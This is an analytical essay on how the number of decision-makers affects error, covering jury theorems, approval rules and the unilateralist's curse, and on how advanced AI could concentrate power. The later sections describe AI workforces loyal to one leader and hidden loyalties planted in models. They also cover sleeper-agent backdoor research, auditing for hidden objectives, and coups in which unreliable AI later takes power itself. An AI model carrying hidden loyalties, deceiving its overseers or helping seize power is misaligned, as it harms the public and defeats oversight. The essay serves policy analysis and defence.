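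An AI adviser does have one practical advantage over a courtier. A ruler can test it on thousands of past questions whose answers he knows, see how often it flatters him, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Such tests work well for advice about harvests and border incidents. They are much less informative about a decision nobody has faced before, such as whether to release the first AI system able to improve itself, because there are no past cases to check the advice against.

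## How the number of decision-makers changes the chance of error

Adding people to a decision can make a mistake much less likely or much more likely, depending mainly on whether they must agree or can each act alone. *People who must agree* are those inside one state or company whose consent or labour a decision needs. *Independent actors* are separate states, companies or groups, each able to act without the others' consent. A president who needs his cabinet's approval is less likely to act on a mistake than one who doesn't, but a dangerous technology is more likely to be released if ten governments could each release it than if only one could.

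### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for letting more people decide. Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and the majority decides. Each member has the same chance p of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

A majority of three is right if all three members are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

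P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65 per cent, which is already better than one person's 60. For any odd number n of people, with C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j people out of n, the formula becomes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above n/2

| Group size | Each member right 60% of the time | Right 51% of the time | Right 40% of the time |
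|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 52% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 54% | 15% |

In a large group, the share of members who are right will be close to p. If p is above a half, that share is probably a majority, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The last column shows that when p is below a half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

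A whole group can easily be worse than a coin toss on a particular question. The three advisers in the earlier example each knew more advantages of the worse plan, so they would all have voted for it, and a hundred more advisers with the same pattern of knowledge would not have helped. It is also hard to know in advance which column applies, particularly when nobody has faced a similar decision. The theorem is a good reason to consult more people only if they are likely to be somewhat better than chance.

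### Who has to approve

Many important decisions are about whether to go ahead with a project, and they can be wrong in two ways, by approving a harmful project or by rejecting a good one. A rule that prevents one error tends to cause the other. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), compares organisations by how many approvals a project needs. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project has to pass every level, while in a polyarchy it goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. A committee that requires, say, a majority is between the two.

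Suppose that five people judge independently, and that each approves a harmful project with probability 0.1 and a good one with probability 0.8. If a project needs at least k approvals out of n, its chance of going ahead is:

P(goes ahead) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where p is 0.1 for a harmful project and 0.8 for a good one.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
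|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of the five can approve | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| At least two must approve | 8% | 99% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 94% |
| At least four must approve | 0.05% | 74% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 33% |

A group that decides by majority vote is less likely than a single decision-maker to approve a harmful project, and also less likely to block a good one. A group that requires unanimity is about 10,000 times less likely than a single decision-maker to approve a harmful project, but it blocks two out of three good projects.

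The best rule depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one number:

β = (share of harmful projects × loss from each) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from each)

A good project gets exactly three approvals about 20 per cent of the time, and a harmful one does so about 0.8 per cent of the time. The ratio is roughly 25, so three approvals are enough to go ahead if β is below 25. The same calculation for four approvals gives 910. If good and harmful projects are equally common, the five people should therefore insist on unanimity only if a harmful project would do more than 910 times as much damage as a good one would do good. That would be far too cautious for a new kind of photocopier, but it could be reasonable for a technology that might kill everybody or keep a dictator in power for centuries. If the damage would be more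 than about 33,000 times the good, the project should not go ahead even if all five approve.

Strict rules are especially hard on new ideas, which even experts find difficult to judge. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives the example of photocopying, in which almost every large office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous 1973 paper on pricing financial options before one of them reversed its decision. If there had been only one equipment company or one economics journal, these ideas might have taken much longer to gain acceptance.

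Columbus benefited in the same way from Europe's many courts. But Sah also points out that the projects a decision-maker sees in a polyarchy are worse on average than the original pool, because they include some that others have already turned down. Each decision-maker should therefore demand better evidence than if she were the only one. The Spanish monarchs had reason to be more sceptical of Columbus than the Portuguese king, who had heard the proposal first.

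### The unilateralist's curse

The 41 per cent in the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken optimist decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive it from the any-one rule. A harmful project fails to go ahead only if all N actors refuse it. If each refuses with probability 1 − p, and they judge independently, then:

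P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent for five actors, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for 20. All the actors in this model want the best for everyone, none is reckless, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The bias towards going ahead comes entirely from the rule that any one actor can do so alone, because the pessimists' errors then have no effect.

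In the fuller version, a project has a true value V, which is negative if it is harmful. Each actor sees V plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the result is above zero. If V is −1, a single actor goes ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent. If V is +1, all four would almost never hold back.

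The curse resembles a problem in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. The curse is also closely related to Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while its highest estimate tends to move further above the truth. A majority vote depends on the middle of the group, but when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends only on the highest estimate.

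Bostrom and colleagues give several historical examples. The clearest is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many landowners could have brought them in, and in 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Rabbits soon became one of the country's worst pests. The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is harder to judge. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he kept quiet. When war came he told colleagues, and according to Bostrom and colleagues this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb. These examples show that the unilateralist's curse can happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

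The same mathematics applies in reverse to vetoes. If any one of five people can block a good project, the person who most underestimates its value decides the outcome, so a unanimity rule lets only 33 per cent of good projects through. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution in this way, though they often do so to protect their own interests rather than because they have misjudged the common good.

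Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel the bias, a rule they call the principle of conformity. They describe three ways to do this:

- **Share information before deciding.** If everybody sees the same evidence, the optimist may discover his mistake. But people often disagree even after a full discussion, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share, as with the recipe for a virus.
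- **Discount your own estimate.** An actor should ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and refused. When projects are as likely to be good as bad, in one version of the model, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54 rather than above zero, and four should wait for an estimate above 1. With four actors, this cuts the chance of a project worth −1 going ahead from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.
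- **Let the group decide.** The actors can hold a vote, obey an existing law, or at least ask themselves how a vote would go. They can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them.

Discounting requires no communication, so it is attractive to rivals who don't trust each other. But few people can do the calculation, and those who most need to do it are probably the most confident that they don't need to. Voting is more realistic, and the biologists who paused their experiments before the Asilomar conference did something close to it. Voting is harder between states. A national law stops the most optimistic laboratory in a country, but the outcome for the world then depends on the most permissive country.

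Giving a vote only to states that can build a weapon also excludes many that would have voted no. A state that thinks the weapon too dangerous may never develop the ability to build it.

One objection is that humanity owes a lot to people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following the principle of conformity might not have made history better overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that unilateral action has generally been beneficial.

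Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that people in the past often deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone could have brought them closer to the right balance. This reply seems sound, but it also limits the principle, because many people still work in organisations that punish dissent. The historical record is more misleading about the worst risks, because nobody would be left to record a unilateral action that killed everyone.

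In the model, actors also learn nothing from one another. In reality, a government that sees 19 others refrain from using a technology has good evidence that it should refrain too, if it is willing to consider why they did. Rivalry can make error more likely than it is in the model, since models of races between developers suggest that fear of coming second is a further reason to act too soon.

### When people make the same mistake

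Everything so far assumes independent errors. Correlated errors are mistakes that several people make together because they share information, training or incentives. Suppose n people estimate something, each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the group's average error is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

Independent people would have an error variance of σ² divided by their number. So the group is worth this many independent people:

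n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 25 people and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 25 ÷ 5.8, or about four independent people. If each of the 25 is right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority will be right perhaps two-thirds of the time, rather than the 85 per cent expected if they were independent. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because even a million people with this correlation are equivalent to no more than five independent ones. A ruler with 25 advisers would gain more from finding a few who read different reports or have had different careers than from doubling the number. If all 25 take their view from the same AI model, the correlation could be close to 1, and the ruler would effectively have one adviser.

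Requiring unanimity gives much less protection when people share the same mistakes. In the earlier example, five people each approve a harmful project 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five approve it about once in 100,000 cases. If half of each person's risk comes from a misleading report that convinces all five, and their other errors remain independent, they all approve it in about 5 per cent of cases.

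| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful project goes ahead, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five can approve | 41% | 28% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 5% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 5% |

Each person is as reliable as before, but a unanimity rule is now about 5,000 times more likely to let the harmful project through. The majority and unanimity rules are also now almost equally safe, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared report. Requiring more people to approve a project therefore does little good if they have all read the same summary.

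When several actors can each use a technology without the others' consent, the risk is lower if they tend to make the same errors. Five governments that always make the same errors are no more dangerous than one, because none is more optimistic than the rest. Sharing information can therefore weaken the unilateralist's curse by making errors more alike, even if it doesn't improve anyone's judgement.

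### Mistakes over many decisions

Small risks also add up over a series of decisions. If a decision-maker has an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each of 20 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse, in which 20 actors face a single choice. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the decision-maker would have to reduce the chance of error on each decision to about 0.26 per cent, which is beyond most people on difficult questions.

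A committee might make fewer mistakes than a single decision-maker. If five people each have a 5 per cent chance of error and judge independently, their majority is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time. Over 20 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 64 per cent for one person to about 2 per cent for the committee. This advantage would be smaller if the members tended to make the same mistakes.

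But one person's errors are unlikely to be independent from one decision to the next. Suppose, at the other extreme, that 19 rulers out of 20 always judge correctly and the last one always judges badly. The average ruler still has a 5 per cent chance of error on each decision. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 decisions is then 5 per cent, rather than the 64 per cent it would be if errors were independent, but a ruler who makes one mistake makes all 20. Countries under a single ruler would mostly do very well and occasionally do terribly.

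### Do centralised systems vary more?

Sah predicted in 1991 that centralised societies would have more variable results than decentralised ones. He compared a country to a fortune divided equally among investment managers who choose independently. If one manager's annual return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, dividing the money among 25 equally good managers reduces it to 2 points without changing the average return. A country with one decision-maker might get Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Idi Amin of Uganda, while a country with many gets results somewhere in between.

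Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, show that the quality of managers varies more over time if a few people choose all the successors, because those few can fill the organisation with capable managers if they choose well, or incapable ones if they choose badly.

Sah considers two arguments for centralisation: a single authority can coordinate better, and a country that depends on a few people will take more trouble to choose good ones, as imperial China did with its examinations. He answers that coordination causes delays and garbled messages, and that candidates eventually learn to pass the examination without the ability it is meant to test. Examinations also tend to select for the abilities that mattered when they were designed. This would be a serious weakness during the transition to a transformative technology, when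 the useful abilities might change within a few years.

The basic prediction about growth has held up well. In *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, Almeida and Ferreira (2002) found that growth rates differ more among autocracies than among democracies, and vary more over time within an autocracy than within a democracy. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, they found 4.5 times as much variance under dictatorship, which means a standard deviation about 2.1 times as large.

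In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), the economist William Easterly cites several studies, including one by Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2005), that found economic growth varies more in autocracies than in democracies. In Easterly's own data for 1960 to 2008, the standard deviation of yearly growth within a country was 5.4 percentage points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. He deliberately chose the dividing line between the two kinds of regime to maximize the contrast, so another definition would probably give a smaller gap.

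Easterly doubts that economic growth varies more under autocrats because some are good and others bad, since most of the variation occurs while the same person is in power. If the quality of the autocrat were the reason, growth should differ a lot from one autocrat to the next but be fairly steady under each. In one of his samples, covering 107 countries from 1952 to 1999, the standard deviation of growth within a leader's time in office was 5.1 percentage points for autocrats and 2.5 for democrats.

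Average growth under different leaders had a standard deviation of 3.3 points in autocracies, but much of this was luck. When Easterly simulated a world in which leaders made no difference, the standard deviation was still 2.9 points. Removing the luck leaves about √(3.29² − 2.94²), or 1.5 points, for autocracies, and the same calculation gives 1.1 points for democracies. Jones and Olken also found a leader effect of about 1.5 points by studying leaders' deaths in office. On Easterly's numbers, differences between leaders explain only about 4 per cent of the extra variance in autocracies, but this share depends heavily on the sample. His other three samples give zero, about 15 per cent and about half.

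His test could also miss much of what Sah had in mind. Mao launched the Great Leap Forward and then retreated from it while he ruled China. The collapse and the recovery would both count as variation *within* one leader's time in office, although one person's misjudgement did much to cause them. The same fallible ruler may make both excellent and dreadful decisions, and nobody can moderate either.

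*Democracy and Policy Stability* provides some support for this. It reports that fiscal and trade policies change less over time in democracies, and that this explains a large part of the link between democracy and steadier output. Data on policy changes are closer to Sah's mechanism than growth figures are, because governments choose their policies, while growth also depends on things they don't control, such as the weather and the price of oil.

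Autocracies are also poorer, more prone to civil war and more dependent on exporting a few commodities, all of which make growth erratic. Before adjusting for any of these differences, Easterly finds that a country 10 points more democratic on the 20-point Polity scale has a standard deviation of growth about 2 percentage points lower. The difference falls to 1.3 percentage points after he adjusts for civil war, population and commodity exports. When he includes all nine of his other variables, it falls to 0.8 and he can no longer distinguish it from zero. He accepts that this is not evidence against an effect, because the variables overlap so much that the test could easily miss one.

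Companies offer another test, because their chief executives differ in power while the laws and economy are much the same. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only company executive on its board, or also held the other top titles. Share returns and two other measures of performance varied more in companies with powerful chief executives, and the evidence was strongest for founders.

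Risky companies may attract or keep powerful bosses, rather than powerful bosses making companies risky. Founders, for example, often run young companies in fast-changing industries. Adams and colleagues tested for such explanations and still concluded that the pattern was consistent with power causing the variation. They also note that shareholders in an unpredictable business might want to restrain its boss more tightly, which would tend to produce the opposite pattern.

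Other research suggests that chief executives matter little on average. Board Agenda's *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (2021) reports that Bris and Zargari attribute only about 2 per cent of the variation in share returns to chief executives. The effect is larger than it sounds, because 2 per cent of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation about 14 per cent as large as the total. Even so, the research on companies supports the claim that concentrated power widens the range of results, but not the claim that it explains most of that range.

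### Why spread matters more when mistakes are permanent

Sah explains that more variable results are a greater danger when there is a threshold below which recovery becomes very difficult. His example is a country that loses its credit rating and then can't borrow to rebuild. If a country could always recover, good years could make up for bad ones, and it could wait out an Idi Amin and hope for a Lee Kuan Yew. But one bad dictator can take a society below such a threshold within a few years, and the better rulers who follow him inherit the damage.

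Doubling the spread of results can far more than double the chance of an extreme one. Suppose that growth in two countries averages 2 per cent a year and follows a bell curve, with the standard deviations that Easterly found. The economy with the wider spread would shrink by at least 10 per cent about once in 80 years, and the other about once in 700,000 years. Real economies, including those of democracies, crash more often than they would if growth followed a bell curve, so the true contrast is much smaller. Even so, a wider spread has its largest effect on the chance of extreme results.

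Easterly counted the great successes and failures in economic growth among developing countries between 1960 and 2008. Of 89 autocracies, 9 were successes, with income per person growing by more than 4 per cent a year, enough to make them over six times richer by the end. Another 10 were failures, with income per person shrinking by more than 0.5 per cent a year. Of 13 democracies, one was a success and none was a failure. Easterly chose the cut-off for failure to make the total numbers of successes and failures equal, so that balance is not a finding. The lack of failed democracies is only weak evidence that democracies fail less often. If they failed as often as autocracies, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 13 would fail.

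A wide spread of outcomes is sometimes an advantage. A country already heading for disaster may have little to lose from a gamble. And if a hundred companies each try a different design, customers can keep the best one and forget the rest. This works because a failed design mostly hurts its investors. If a technology's failure harmed everyone, successes elsewhere could not make up for it.

People should also weigh the two kinds of error differently when one is permanent, because a committee can usually reconsider a good project it wrongly rejected but cannot undo its approval of an irreversible harmful one. Suppose the five people who must all agree reconsider a rejected project every year for five years, judging it afresh each time. A good project's chance of approval rises from 33 per cent to 86 per cent, while a harmful project's chance remains about 0.005 per cent. If supporters of a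 harmful project can put it to a single ruler five times on the same terms, its chance of approval is 41 per cent, the same as if they had asked five independent rulers once each. People rarely judge anything entirely afresh, so these increases would be smaller in practice. Waiting is also safe for the committee only if nobody else can go ahead in the meantime.

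## How advanced AI could let a few people act without others

A rule that several people must approve a decision prevents mistakes only if those people can refuse. A ruler also depends on a much larger group of soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders, and they can stall, leak information or stay home from work.

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a few thousand mutinous troops took Berlin and declared a new German government. Senior officials refused to work for him, the central bank denied him money, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

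Refusing an order stops it only if enough people refuse. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers took his troops into the city instead, and a court martial sent him to prison.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

In a September 2026 essay, Dean Ball warns that automation could remove this check altogether. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI, though the essay gives only his own views. He observes that states have always needed soldiers and police for force, taxpayers for money and officials to run things. If autonomous weapons, taxes on data centres and automated offices replaced them, a government might not need its people's consent, and they could lose their influence even if they kept voting.

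His point about taxes is the easiest to test, because some governments already fund themselves with oil instead of taxes on their citizens' earnings. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil income made them more autocratic. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and still is. Income that doesn't depend on the population may therefore be fairly harmless in a country with strong institutions. But oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they are only a partial test of what would happen if a government didn't need its people at all.

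Such a change could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push decision-makers in companies and governments to cut human involvement, and they expect those who resist to lose out to competitors. Companies that grow rich this way could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an October 2026 essay, describes two ways an autocrat could use AI against unreliable subordinates. One is to watch them more closely. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials objected, apparently because the system was so effective, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. The other is to replace the subordinates. Russia's digital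 development minister has said that AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

These are announced targets, which governments often miss. If governments met them, though, a dictator would no longer have to choose between able aides and loyal ones, the choice that Egorov and Sonin describe. The essay's main objection is that AI systems don't run themselves, so the dictator would still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists. That would limit his power, and each engineer's refusal would matter far more than a clerk's. But 200 engineers are much easier to watch, pay well and frighten than a million officials.

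### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

The fullest account of how this could lead to a seizure of power is Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors, the simplest of which is an AI workforce that obeys one leader.

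Technically, this requires AI systems that can do the jobs of soldiers or officials and reliably follow orders. Capable robots would also have to be cheap. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1. A leader would need to automate only part of an army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

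Somebody has to let AI systems put the leader's orders above the law. Davidson and his co-authors imagine an army that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots' developers never settle whether they should obey the law or the head of state when the two conflict, which is the gap MacAskill and Moorhouse warned about. In another scenario, a popular president automates the civil service with minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it. Neither leader needs to have planned a coup, since a president may want obedient systems simply because the current officials are slow.

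The obvious safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders. This could make the check on rulers stronger than it is now, or much weaker. Suppose an illegitimate order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom would obey with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If copies of one AI system replace all 20, they will tend either to all obey or to all refuse.

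| Who must carry out the order | Chance that each obeys | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 independent commanders | 80% | 1% |
| One AI system, copied 20 times | 80% | 80% |
| Three independent AI systems | 80% | 51% |
| One AI system trained to refuse more reliably | 1% | 1% |

The figures are invented, and they make human armies look safer than they are, because they treat soldiers as independent when soldiers watch what others do. But they illustrate why Forethought wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. They also illustrate why it matters so much how developers train a system that many units share, since one well-trained system in the last row is as safe as 20 doubtful commanders.

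An AI system's refusal to obey a ruler could be a fragile safeguard, because the ruler can reword the order and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. Human officers would remember being asked before. Developers could build an AI system to remember too, or to alert a court or a legislature.

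It is also hard to decide in advance which orders an AI system should refuse. Courts, parliaments and presidents sometimes disagree about what is legal, and the system may not know enough to judge. A leader with a capable AI adviser could prepare a persuasive legal case for almost anything. Refusal therefore works well against a blatant coup but much less well in a constitutional crisis where both sides claim to be acting legally. Generals may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their orders in battle.

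### Loyalties that nobody can see

A second risk factor in the report is an AI system with a hidden loyalty, which seems to serve an institution but really serves one person. The head of the company that builds the system is probably the person most able to arrange this.

Researchers have already shown that a model can hide a simple aim. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they met a particular cue, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. These models were crude compared with one that could secretly serve someone's interests, which would have to recognise opportunities nobody had described to it in advance. Forethought accepts that hidden loyalties in today's systems would be basic and easy to discover, but expects them to be harder to detect in advanced AI.

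Detection might improve as well. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as an outside customer would, and it failed. One exercise can't show whether auditors would find an objective hidden by a determined company head, but it suggests that their success depends heavily on how much access they get.

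Today, a company's own staff are a political obstacle to planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system, because doing so takes a lot of skilled work and is hard to hide from colleagues. That obstacle shrinks if AI systems take over the research, because a company head could then have them do the work with no human colleague watching. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, so even a careful inspection by the army that bought the final product might come too late. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits that cover the training data and code, as well as security that even senior executives can't bypass.

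Someone with good intentions but poor judgement could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, even though doing so takes deliberate deception. In one of the report's invented scenarios, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse what he builds, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and promises a more rational government. He may sincerely believe that he is saving the country, in which case he is a textbook example of the unilateralist's curse.

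### Access to the strongest systems

The third risk factor is that a few people might have AI much stronger than everyone else's, and could use it for political strategy, propaganda or cyberattacks. This would not require anybody to put AI into an army or a ministry. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computation, one company could run between 1 and 10 billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

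A few people could gain exclusive access to the best AI if there are fewer competing projects or if fewer people inside a company can use it. Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors. The report cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the remaining projects into one to keep the technology from rivals. Inside a company, automation would mean fewer researchers need the best models, and the company's head could demand unrestricted use of those models.

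Safety precautions can have the same effect. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Keeping such a model from criminals is sensible, but it also means fewer people know what the model can do or can use it to defend themselves. Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no one group has them alone. This could work for a legislature or a court that wants its own AI adviser. It is less attractive for skills that are dangerous in anyone's hands, since each additional body could misuse them or have them stolen.

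### How long a lead would have to last

A monopoly on strong AI is dangerous only while it lasts, and no lead among public models has lasted very long. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, had on average matched the best closed models after about three months. In 2024 it had put the gap at about a year. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk that much.

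Rivals have also often overtaken the leading company, but only a few companies compete for first place. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, topped the public ranking Chatbot Arena for most of a year, until March 2024. Over the following 12 months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all took first place. The ranking is based on people's votes between anonymous answers, so it partly measures style. Forethought counts only three companies that had led on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, by April 2025.

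Public models are an imperfect guide to a company's real lead over its rivals, because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recently asked an audience of about 100 people how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research. Roughly 40 of them worked for frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable at the time. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). The audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop more safely. They voted by show of hands, which is a rough measure because people can see how their neighbours vote, but many in the room knew the industry from the inside.

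Three months could be worth more than it sounds, for the reason Karnofsky gives about short leads. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast once a company automates it, and that a rival reaches the same point three months later. Once both are working at the higher speed:

gap, in months of ordinary progress = lead in calendar months × speed-up

The gap is then 3 × 10 = 30 months of ordinary progress, even though the rival is only three months behind. If the leader gives up one month of its lead for safety, the gap falls to 20 months.

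Thirty months is roughly the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody with GPT-5 could have overthrown a government that had only GPT-4. So besides a large gap, the leader needs AI powerful enough to help somebody take over a country, and must complete the takeover before the three months are up. A lead in software does little to speed up an election, a military contract or the construction of a factory. If the only route to power takes two years, a three-month lead is too short unless the leader can use it to hold rivals back. The report suggests that a leader might do this by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

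Theft could end a monopoly sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. A thief would still need enough chips to run the system on a large scale. If the thief is another government, two small groups would have dangerous AI instead of one, and society would not have the broad access that would let it defend itself.

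These limits apply mostly to a company, or to a rebel such as Dr Reeves. A head of government whose army already uses obedient robots needs no technical lead, because the robots don't have to be better than anyone else's. A government could also lengthen a short lead by merging its country's AI projects, which Davidson and his co-authors think might keep it ahead of domestic rivals for many years. The prospect of competitors catching up is therefore a weaker safeguard against a president than against a lone company head.

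### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most detailed public estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader come to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and would be able to stop it.

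The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who doubts either condition should expect a lower overall chance of this outcome. With an illustrative 70 per cent chance of superintelligence this century and an illustrative 50 per cent chance that developers then learn to control it, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 8 per cent. This leaves out coups that use unreliable AI, which Forethought thinks could succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

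The 23 per cent combines nonplus's gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Like other calculations built on guesses, it can show where people disagree but can't settle the question. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because other people can check the reason behind it, which is that governments have armies and police while companies don't.

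*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The panel expected power centralisation to be among the five most severe risks of the next five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. In that case, it gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. With practical precautions, only five risks, including power centralisation, remained above 10 per cent.

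"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a political harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss is a far lower threshold than control of the future by 25 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm on their scale may not match, and that slightly different wording could have moved some risks across the 10 per cent line. Their figures are averages of personal beliefs, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test them against.

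The two numbers therefore measure different things, and neither confirms the other. In both cases, though, people who study AI closely don't regard extreme concentration of power as far-fetched. It would still be a very large change. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent. Power would have to become many times more concentrated than in any state so far, and every other government would have a strong reason to resist.

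### Governments and the companies they depend on

Two recent disputes support nonplus's view that governments can stop companies. Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the Pentagon unless the Pentagon promised not to use its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), that label would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic sued. Later, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Persuasion reports that the company had to disable both.

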